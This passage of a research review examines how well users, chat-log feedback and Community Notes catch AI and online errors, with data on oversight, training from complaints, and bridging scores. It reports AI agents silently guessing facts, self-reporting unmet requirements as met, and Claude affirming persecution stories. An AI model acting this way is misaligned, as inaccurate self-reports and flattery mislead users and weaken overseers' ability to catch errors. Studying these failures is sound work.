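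In the first experiment, participants ran several tasks at once and could inspect every step. One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong. But when the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the software prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

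The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The exact difference is unreliable because each format was tested on only two wrong answers, and these differed between formats. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a mistake in one step can be easy to miss when the overall plan is sensible.

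For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked it to the record of the agent's actions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The ticks on the checklist were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

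People can also miss defects when they are able to test the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents and checked their work by running tests and inspecting outputs. They still failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The share of defects they found varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. A developer therefore couldn't use users' confidence, or how much they checked, to decide which approvals to trust.

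Some of these studies lasted about an hour or less per person, and longer use could make supervision better or worse. DeepMind's raters improved with practice, but checking was their only job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who use agents for long periods lose the skills and attention that supervision requires. For example, when an agent keeps asking for permission, its user learns to approve without reading. They warn that developers could make the problem worse by training on those approvals. Their position paper relies on other people's research, so the size of the effect in everyday use remains uncertain.

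### Errors users catch and errors they miss

People are most likely to catch an error when they can see it and already know what the right result would look like. Easy cases include the wrong pizza order, a program that crashes, and a reply that ignores the request. People should also catch errors about local facts, but none of these experiments asked them about their own town or trade, so the argument for users' local knowledge is still mainly theoretical.

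People can also miss a mistake when they know the right answer, if the mistake is not visible in the output. Everyone in the aquarium study knew where they lived, but most did not notice that the agent had assumed they lived somewhere else. When the researchers listed the agent's assumptions in the second study, some participants used the list to find errors. Developers could probably get more corrections, with little effort, by having models state what they assumed about the user.

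People tend to miss errors that they could find only by gathering their own evidence, such as an invented quotation, a guessed price or a defect that simple tests don't trigger. They also miss errors that please them. In both cases the user is satisfied, and the developer gets either praise or no feedback at all.

Users sometimes notice errors but don't mind them. One participant in the first agent study noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Five may have been enough for that user, but a developer measuring coverage would have missed a report of a real error.

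Recruited participants probably catch more errors than ordinary users do, because they know their task is to check, the researchers pay them, and there are many errors to find. In the final agent study, half of the answers were wrong. Someone using a chatbot to plan dinner doesn't have these reasons to look for errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study what users do in real settings. The samples are also narrow. Allen's participants were not representative of Americans, and the people checking the browser agent all worked in technology.

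Experiments may, however, understate the precision of user corrections, because participants must judge every item, including those they know nothing about, while users can stay silent unless they are sure. Yet the freedom to choose what to correct also lets organised groups target the same answer, and Allen and colleagues caution that their results may not hold where people choose what they rate.

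## Chat logs: what users say when a model is wrong

Logs of ordinary conversations show how often users object without being asked, whereas in experiments researchers ask people to judge every answer. Most of the public research relies on two collections. WildChat began with over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out and compare models, so more of its users are testing the model than relying on it.

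### Finding feedback in a log

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers have a language model read them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral, their five categories of feedback and had it copy out every passage in which a user gave feedback. A script then discarded any passage that didn't appear in the user's own messages. In the test conversations, a human reader had found 101 pieces of feedback. Mixtral reported 134, of which 58 were correct. It missed 43, and more than half of its reports were incorrect, though many of those cases were debatable.

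Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations. Two readers agreed fairly well on what counted as feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked were correct identifications. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and current ones would probably do better.

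The reported frequency of feedback depends heavily on what researchers count as feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error or demanding a revision. It found dissatisfaction in 9.1% of conversations and satisfaction in 3.7%. Liu and colleagues sampled 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in the second user message in 30 of them. They count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. GPT-4 may also have missed some feedback, which would explain part of the gap. The percentage of chats in which users complain is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reporting it explains what it counted.

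In the studies, complaints outnumber praise. Mixtral labeled about 15 cases negative for each positive one in LMSYS, and GPT-4 labeled two and a half times as many WildChat conversations dissatisfied as satisfied. This makes sense, because users may get a better answer by correcting the model but have nothing to gain by thanking it. The complaints are not mainly about refusals, which made up less than 3% of replies in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

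Conversations also contain far more feedback than rating buttons collect. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback.

### Failures that draw no complaint

To estimate coverage, researchers have to find the errors that users let pass. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. Users gave a clear sign of trouble in only 12% of the failed conversations and no overt sign in 79%, and the remaining 9% were mixed. In one common type of silent failure, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In another, the model answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and neither points this out.

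In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign is 50%, compared with 79% overall. The most common type of silent failure is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation, but some people who do this have got what they wanted.

The labels also come from models. Three models tagged each message for signs such as frustration or an ignored correction, and Opus then classified the conversation from the tags alone. GPT-5.4 agreed with Opus on 94% of cases in a test sample, which shows that the method is consistent, but a human expert might not find the same failures.

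An older sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, cited by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, provides a rough check. Annotators marked 48 errors in it but only 11 pieces of user feedback. Even if each piece concerned a different error, users responded to only 23% of the errors. The two datasets differ in almost every respect, but both suggest that users don't comment on most errors.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, a meaningful drop. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that result is uninformative because no user read the new answers, so none could have complained about them.

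Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where users are often experts and can run the code. In creative writing, the model more often missed what the user wanted without either side mentioning it. A developer that ranked its model's weaknesses by number of complaints would probably overrate coding problems and underrate problems in subjects where users can't check the answer.

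### Objections to correct answers

Log studies have measured users' silence much better than their false corrections. The closest evidence on false corrections comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which examines WildChat conversations where a user stated a position and the model clearly challenged or endorsed it. One language model labelled whether the user's next message pushed back, which includes asking doubting questions and insisting on the original point. A language model also judged whether the chat model's position was correct.

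When the model challenged what users had said, 23.8% of those who replied pushed back if the model was wrong and 19.3% if it was right. When the model endorsed what users had said, 12.2% pushed back if it was wrong and 7.2% if it was right. Users' reactions therefore depended more on whether the model disagreed with them than on whether it was wrong.

Suppose 80% of a model's challenges are correct (an invented base rate). In 1,000 challenges, users would object to 154 of the 800 correct ones and 48 of the 200 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the objections would be mistaken. A reviewer who read only the disputed cases would find the model wrong in 24% of them, only slightly more than the 20% in a random sample.

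These figures are uncertain. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 144 of the challenges, users had pushed back on 26.6% of the wrong ones and 13.8% of the correct ones, a much clearer difference. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would find the model wrong in about a third of disputed cases. The two labellers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), and Huang had not planned this comparison. "Wrong" also often meant that the model had objected or refused without good reason, rather than misstated a fact.

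The sample also consists of arguments about claims the user had already made, when people are likely to resist changing their minds. Someone who reports that a shop has closed or a program crashes may well be right more often. No log study here checks ordinary corrections against independently established facts, which is the largest gap in this evidence.

Simulated users would give a developer a misleadingly good impression of user corrections. Huang had a GPT-based simulator write the next message in the same conversations, and the simulator pushed back against 49% of wrong challenges and 21% of correct ones. It even disputed endorsements of the position it was supposed to hold, apparently because it knew the position was false, which real users often don't know.

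### What users praise

Praise is also an unreliable guide to good behaviour, since it can mean opposite things in different groups of users. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. In examples they read, users praised models for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise also scored lowest for quality, and many came from people trying to get around a model's safety rules, who praised it to encourage it further. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored highest for quality, perhaps because those users had set a hard task and the model had done it well.

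*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, found a related problem in the ratings of Claude. The researchers used an automated system to score 1.5 million consumer conversations for their potential to disempower the user, meaning to leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the disempowering conversations, Claude confirmed stories of persecution or wrote users' romantic messages for them word for word.

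In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given right after Claude's reply would not reflect that regret.

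The study measures a conversation's potential for harm and in most cases can't establish that harm followed. People who choose to rate a chat may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to defer to an AI. Still, the result is consistent with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where participants rated flattering answers higher. It also suggests that waiting for complaints would be a poor way to find these conversations.

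The company's usual training tools might not correct the problem either. On artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

### The dispute over training

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps produce a better answer. They took requests where the user had complained about the first answer and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs. It answered each request twice, once with only the original request and once with the rejected answer and the complaint as well. A reward model then compared the two answers.

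On LMSYS requests, the version written with the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48%, or about even, when it was also given the complaint. So the complaint changed the answer in ways that mattered only to a judge given the complaint, and even then it brought no overall advantage.

They also trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on both kinds of answer. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat data.

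| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Favour praised replies, suppress criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

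Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback. Training with the complaints gave the best results on the short questions. On the harder WildBench requests, however, Mistral scored 24 points lower than when trained on answers to random requests, and Vicuna scored slightly lower than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows them less closely. The simplest method, which uses only whether a reaction was positive or negative, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

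Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the automated graders missed the value of feedback. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 2,000 answers containing planted errors and 1,000 real answers that users had complained about, once with the feedback and once without. On the real answers, the larger model dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. The smaller model did so in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without. Yet an LLM judge comparing the two revisions chose the one written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the larger model and 52% to 35% for the smaller.

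Some of those preferences could be reasonable, since both versions may have fixed the fault, so the researchers selected the cases where only the version with feedback had dealt with the complaint. The judge preferred that version in just 34% of 215 cases for the larger model and 54% of 274 for the smaller.

Their explanation is that a model tends to overlook the same faults when judging that it fails to fix when writing. They tested this with planted errors. The larger model judged pairs of revisions by the smaller one, in which only one revision had removed the error. It chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback. They also found that feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge tended to prefer improvements in style.

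Two other results support their criticism of graders. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers, it tended to pick the kind that users had disliked, until the researchers gave it a summary of what each user wanted. The reward model that Liu and colleagues used had already performed poorly in Don-Yehiya's 2024 study. After two small models were trained on praised replies, a human annotator preferred their answers in 69% and 81.5% of comparisons, but the reward model favored them in 48% and 60%.

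### How far the reply succeeds

The reply is convincing about planted errors, because the researchers knew which answer was faulty. It is much less convincing about real complaints, where the claim that the judge chose wrongly depends on another automated score. That score agreed poorly with human annotators and counts giving in to a mistaken user as a success. So some of the revisions the score credited probably didn't fix the problem, and the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the answer that ignored the complaint.

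The judge also compared the revisions without seeing the complaint. If a request was ambiguous, the judge couldn't tell from it which reading the user meant. Some of the judge's apparent blind spot is therefore missing information, which a developer could supply. Liu's reward model went from 19% to 48% when it had the complaint, so this information can make a large difference. But 48% is only about even, so the missing complaint doesn't explain all of Liu's result.

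The two teams also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first filtered out the roughly half of complaints that expressed one person's wishes, while Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without filtering them. If half of those complaints were also personal, training would have taught the models to apply individual users' wishes to everyone, which would likely make them worse at clearly worded requests. Both teams could then be right, because the logs could contain valuable corrections mixed with enough other material to spoil the training.

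That is still a conjecture, because the reply involved no training and doesn't show how many real corrections are true. Experts could test it better by checking a sample of real complaints, but the annotators in this study found that even comparing two long revisions was too hard to do reliably.

For the planted errors, feedback that explained the fix raised the repair rate by 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Feedback that named the problem raised it by 6 to 17 points, and feedback that only said the answer was wrong raised it by 3 to 10. A thumbs-down is most like the last kind, so a developer could get considerably more useful feedback from the same user by adding a box for an explanation.

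### Learning from dissatisfaction

Since complaints are more common than praise, Wang and colleagues designed a training method, DRIFT, around them. They took about 11,000 WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had detected dissatisfaction. In each training pair, the rejected answer is the one the user complained about. The preferred answer is a new one by the model being trained, which is given the complaint and told to improve. The model then learns by reducing

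−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the new answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the new answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It is the same whether or not the complaint was justified, and whether or not the new answer fixed anything.

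DRIFT raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.7 to 51.7 and of a 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.4. A rival method that learned from the scarcer conversations with satisfied users made both models worse. On AlpacaEval 2, another automated test, DRIFT raised the smaller model's win rate by 9 points and the larger one's by 12. Automated judges tend to favor longer answers, though, and after a correction for length these gains shrank to 3 and 2 points.

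The source of the gains is also unclear. The rejected answers came from old versions of ChatGPT, while the preferred ones came from a newer model. DRIFT may have taught the model to avoid what users complained about, or just to write less like those old versions.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method that tries to separate corrections from personal wishes before training. SLIFT splits each message into parts and sorts them by what the original request required. A part that any valid answer would have to satisfy, such as a factual correction, changes the model's default behaviour. An optional refinement, such as adding a kitchen analogy, trains a second component that reads the finished answer and decides whether to suggest a change. Unclear remarks and new requests have no effect.

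In real conversations, one model classified 19% of the parts as necessary corrections, 43% as optional and 38% as unusable. In a separate check, feedback was fully usable in 50.4% of real tasks and 97.0% of tasks with simulated users. This gap, like Huang's results, is a reason to distrust methods tested only on simulated complaints.

The gains from real feedback were modest. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2, but its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. On new requests from the same source, its win rate against the original answers rose by about one point. Merging the two kinds of update lowered the instruction-following score by 2 points, which supports keeping them separate.

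One weakness of SLIFT as a form of oversight is that the model being corrected also sorts the corrections. A developer most needs the corrections that supply facts the model lacks, but the model may classify those as irrelevant or in conflict with the request.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Most users say nothing about an answer, but they still scroll, pause and reread. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 paid online workers question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. They recorded the workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. In about half the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker chose the better reply.

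A trained reward model predicted the worker's choice from the text alone about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% with mouse and gaze data. Mouse data alone gave 63% and gaze data alone 61%. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll to read them and tend to read further into an answer they like.

The researchers then used these predictions to tune eight small models. On a ten-point scale, an LLM judge scored the tuned models 0.35 points above the untuned ones when the predictions used mouse data, and 0.12 points above when they used only text. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. Tuning on the workers' stated choices produced a gain of only 0.11, but the researchers used a different tuning method for those, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence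 than stated choices.

Mouse data is easy to collect, and a developer could use it to learn something about the many users who leave without comment. But collecting it without consent would invade users' privacy, and the study measured only what people preferred. The researchers chose topics that the workers had heard of but didn't know well, and the answers rarely contained errors that were obvious to the workers. Someone who believes a false answer may read it to the end with as much interest as a true one.

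## The record of Community Notes: accuracy, speed and coverage

Community Notes is the best-documented system of crowd correction, because X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code. The October 2026 release contained 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 56 studies of the system or close variants. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have built their own versions on X's algorithm but keep their code and data private, so almost all the evidence on crowd correction at this scale comes from X.

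### From request to display

X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, describe how it works. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, need at least six months of activity on the site, a verified phone number and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes often enough.

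Any user can request a note on a post. If enough people do, X alerts contributors whose earlier notes did well. Contributors can also write a note on any post they come across. They mark the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explain why and usually link to a source. At first only other contributors can see the note, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the ratings earn it Helpful status, X shows it to everyone under the post.

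Community Notes contributors can write a note defending a post as "not misleading", but only other raters will see it. Wack and Warren examined the scoring code and found that it bars these notes from public display, however well people rate them. These notes make up 19.6% of the total.

### Agreement between opponents

During the pilot, Twitter displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side, so the company replaced the vote count with the bridging algorithm. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out its central formula. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

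r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the average tendency of all raters to approve notes, iᵤ is the leniency of this rater, iₙ is the helpfulness of the note, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so people who usually approve the same notes get similar numbers. When the rater and the note lean the same way, the last term is positive, and the algorithm attributes part of the approval to shared opinion instead of the note's quality.

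X's basic rule is to display a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. In an invented example, 16 people of average leniency rate two notes. Twelve of them have a viewpoint of +1 (call them left-leaning), four have a viewpoint of −1 (right-leaning), and μ is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
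| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint of the note | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

Let iₙ be a note's helpfulness and fₙ its viewpoint. The left-leaning raters gave note A a 1, so 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1. The right-leaning raters gave it a 0, so 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.3, which is too low for the note to be shown. Both sides gave note B an average rating of 0.75, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. If another 100 left-leaning people approved note A, its average rating would rise to 0.97, but its helpfulness would still be 0.3.

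The real algorithm estimates all these numbers together from the whole history of ratings, and it is less likely to give a high score to a note with few ratings. It also removes raters who often disagree with the final outcomes. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it measures raters' reliability against the crowd's own verdicts.

A high-scoring note could still be false if both sides share a misconception, and strong enough dislike from one side will keep a true note from scoring high.

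### Accuracy

The best direct check of accuracy covers notes on COVID-19 vaccines. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that John Ayers and colleagues found 657 such notes from the year to December 2023. They judged a random sample of 205, and the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers rated 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Nearly half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7% relied on sources such as blogs or tabloids.

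That result is impressive for unpaid volunteers, but it probably applies only to the notes that passed the filter. The 657 notes came from a set of 45,783 for the year, a small number compared with the 1.6 million that contributors wrote in the system's first four years. Most of the notes also addressed obvious misinformation, on a subject with a large scientific literature. The volunteers were passing on what experts had already established, so the study provides little evidence about the local knowledge that Hayek had in mind.

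A rougher check covers all subjects. X users can tag Grok, the site's AI assistant, in a public reply to ask whether a post is true. Wack and Warren sampled these requests from January and February 2026, covering 29,294 posts, and looked up the notes on each post. Grok judged 19,042 of the posts true or false. Based on their figures, Grok had judged about 80% of the posts with a displayed note to be false. In more than a third of the other cases, the note added context or corrected a detail without disputing the post's main claim.

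But Grok's verdicts are a weak substitute for ground truth. Perplexity, another AI model with web search, agreed with only about four in five of them. In a separate study of 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3%.

An incorrect draft note can do harm even if X never displays it. On October 18, 2025, MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. A draft note on X claimed that the footage was from 2017. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (CJR, 2025) reports that an AI bot wrote the draft and that contributors never approved it. But people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a since-deleted post. The fact-checking site PolitiFact confirmed the date using a television monitoring service and similar footage from five local stations. It also noted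 that Grok had repeated the claim in some replies.

The bridging algorithm worked in this case, since the false note never appeared under the video. The draft spread because contributors could see it before anyone had checked it, and because a screenshot of a draft looks official. A developer who let a chatbot read users' unreviewed corrections would take a similar risk, because the chatbot could repeat one user's mistake to many others.

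### Effect on spread

The effect of a note on a post's spread is hard to measure because posts with notes tend to be unusually popular, and almost every post spreads more slowly as it ages, even without a note. Researchers therefore have to estimate how the same post would have spread if it had not received a note.

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that notes reduced later reposts by 46.1%. The study used a method called synthetic control, which compares each post that displayed a note with a weighted average of posts that didn't. The weights are chosen so that the average spread in the same way as the real post until the note appeared. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

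Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) estimated in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* that displaying a note reduced a post's subsequent reposts by 61.2%. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each noted post's reposts with the change for a post that had a similar author and similar content but no displayed note. For example, if a post fell from 100 reposts an hour to 30 after its note while its match fell from 100 to 77, the noted post would be assumed to have slowed to 77 anyway, so the note's effect would be the drop from 77 to 30, or 61%. The estimated effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth, and it was weaker for political posts and for accounts with many followers.

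The studies cover different posts, which may explain the difference between the two figures. With either method, the estimated effect of a note could include the effects of other events. If a news outlet debunks a post, for example, raters may approve a note just as readers lose interest in sharing the post. Chuai and colleagues found no sign that the spread of noted posts was already slowing faster than that of their matches before the note appeared, but this doesn't rule out an event that coincided with the note.

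In Slaughter's study, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6% over a post's whole life. In Chuai's, the reduction was 14.9% over the first 36 hours. Both figures are about a quarter of the reduction after the note was displayed, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. These figures cover only posts that received a displayed note. Most misleading posts never get one, so the reduction in misleading posts' reach across X as a whole must be much smaller.

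According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, people were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with only an undisplayed note. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable improvement in what they post later.

### Where the hours go

Estimates of the delay vary because researchers measure it from different starting points. Mohammadi and colleagues measured from when a note was written to when it reached Helpful status, which took an average of 26 hours between January 2021 and January 2025. Chuai and colleagues measured from when the post was published and found a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 62.9 hours. The mean was much higher because some notes appear days late. On average, posts with displayed notes had received half the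 reposts of their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

Most of the delay seems to come from reaching agreement, because people object to false posts quickly. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors typically wrote the first note about half an hour after someone first asked Grok about the post. The notes that X displayed typically appeared 7.3 hours after that first question.

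Community Notes would reduce reposts much more if raters agreed on them faster. Chuai and colleagues estimated that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note in their study had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that appeared after more than 24 hours would have had no statistically significant effect on the total.

### Coverage

In the four years to January 2025, X displayed only 8.3% of the notes that contributors wrote. Another 87.7% stayed in a category called "Needs More Ratings". The displayed share was similar in the October 2026 release, at about 8.5% of the total (267,538 notes).

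That category's name is misleading, because many notes in it have plenty of ratings but not enough agreement. Contributors wrote 90 notes on Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, captioned "Election Interference". That was more than on any other post in Mohammadi's data, and none reached Helpful status. On posts that people asked Grok about, 91.6% of the notes in which contributors called the post misleading had at least five ratings.

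To measure coverage, researchers have to start from a set of false posts, including those that nobody wrote a note about, rather than from the notes people wrote. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, does this for Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about the storms ever received a visible note. Those notes took 46 hours on average to appear, though people deciding whether to evacuate would have needed them much sooner.

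Wack and Warren sampled 29,294 posts that somebody had doubted. Of these, 84.4% had no note at all and 3.3% had a displayed one. These figures understate coverage, because Grok judged about half of the posts true, and those needed no correction. Of the posts it judged false, 7.0% had a displayed note. Contributors had flagged only 25.4% of these false posts as misleading, and X displayed a note on just over a quarter of those, because the notes on the rest didn't pass.

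How many notes pass depends on the subject. Contributors wrote notes on 20.2% of the posts about politics and government and 15.2% of those about technology, but X displayed notes on only 2.7% of the political posts, compared with 5.1% of the technology posts. Among posts with notes, political ones were therefore less than half as likely as technology ones to have a note displayed. This gap is to be expected when a rule requires opponents to agree, and it means the system is weakest on the subjects where people most want to correct each other.

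### Notes and Grok

In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer a question. Of the posts that eventually had a displayed note, only 5.7% had one before anyone asked Grok about them. Grok also covers far more posts, because it answers nearly everyone who asks, while Community Notes contributors choose what to write about. The sample contains about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note.

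The two systems work differently, though. X shows a displayed note to everyone who sees the post, while Grok's reply sits in the thread below. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the replies usually reached only small audiences. Nobody approves a reply before it appears, and only 30.4% of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. In the Boston case, Grok spread the false draft while volunteers were still declining to approve it.

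Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which a displayed note can't do, and it rated about half of the posts people doubted as accurate. An oversight system for AI models would also need to handle mistaken objections, since users often dispute correct answers.

### The supply of volunteers

By October 2025, almost 1.3 million people had enrolled in Community Notes and more than 280,000 had written a note, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. A small minority makes most of the contributions. One account, which was probably automated, had written 33,186 notes by January 2025. Its notes warned about cryptocurrency scams and always linked to the same antivirus website.

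Many people who start writing notes don't continue. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. From March 2024 to May 2025, the share of notes reaching Helpful status fell from 13.1% to 8.2%. Some writers may have left because their notes weren't published. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding from *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) that having a note published raises the retention of first-time writers by 5%, but that effect is far too small to explain the whole decline.

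Effort is probably part of the problem too. To rate a note properly, a person has to open its sources and check them against the post, and X doesn't pay anyone to do it. X raises a rater's score when their rating matches the note's final status, but raters can also improve that score by guessing which notes will succeed, which takes less work than checking them. Volunteers also divide their effort unevenly. In Wack and Warren's sample, notes criticising posts that Grok judged true received a median of 79 ratings, compared with 45 for notes on posts it judged false. Raters may be drawn more to disputes than to straightforward errors.

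Grok may have reduced volunteers' motivation. According to Indicator's description of their working paper, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival on X in March 2025 to project participation without it. In the following three months, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. This is suggestive, but the method attributes the effects of anything else that changed that spring to Grok, and three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Retention had already been falling since 2023.

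Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that people asked Grok about and the posts that received notes, and Grok's involvement with a post did not predict whether it would later receive notes. They concluded that the two systems complement each other. These results don't rule out that Grok reduces interest in Community Notes overall, since its existence could make a person lose interest even if it hasn't answered a question about any particular post.

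The decline so far also started from a high level. Contributors wrote about 1.5 million notes between January 2025 and October 2026, nearly as many as in the previous four years, though AI bots have written some of them since September 2025.

### Versions on other platforms

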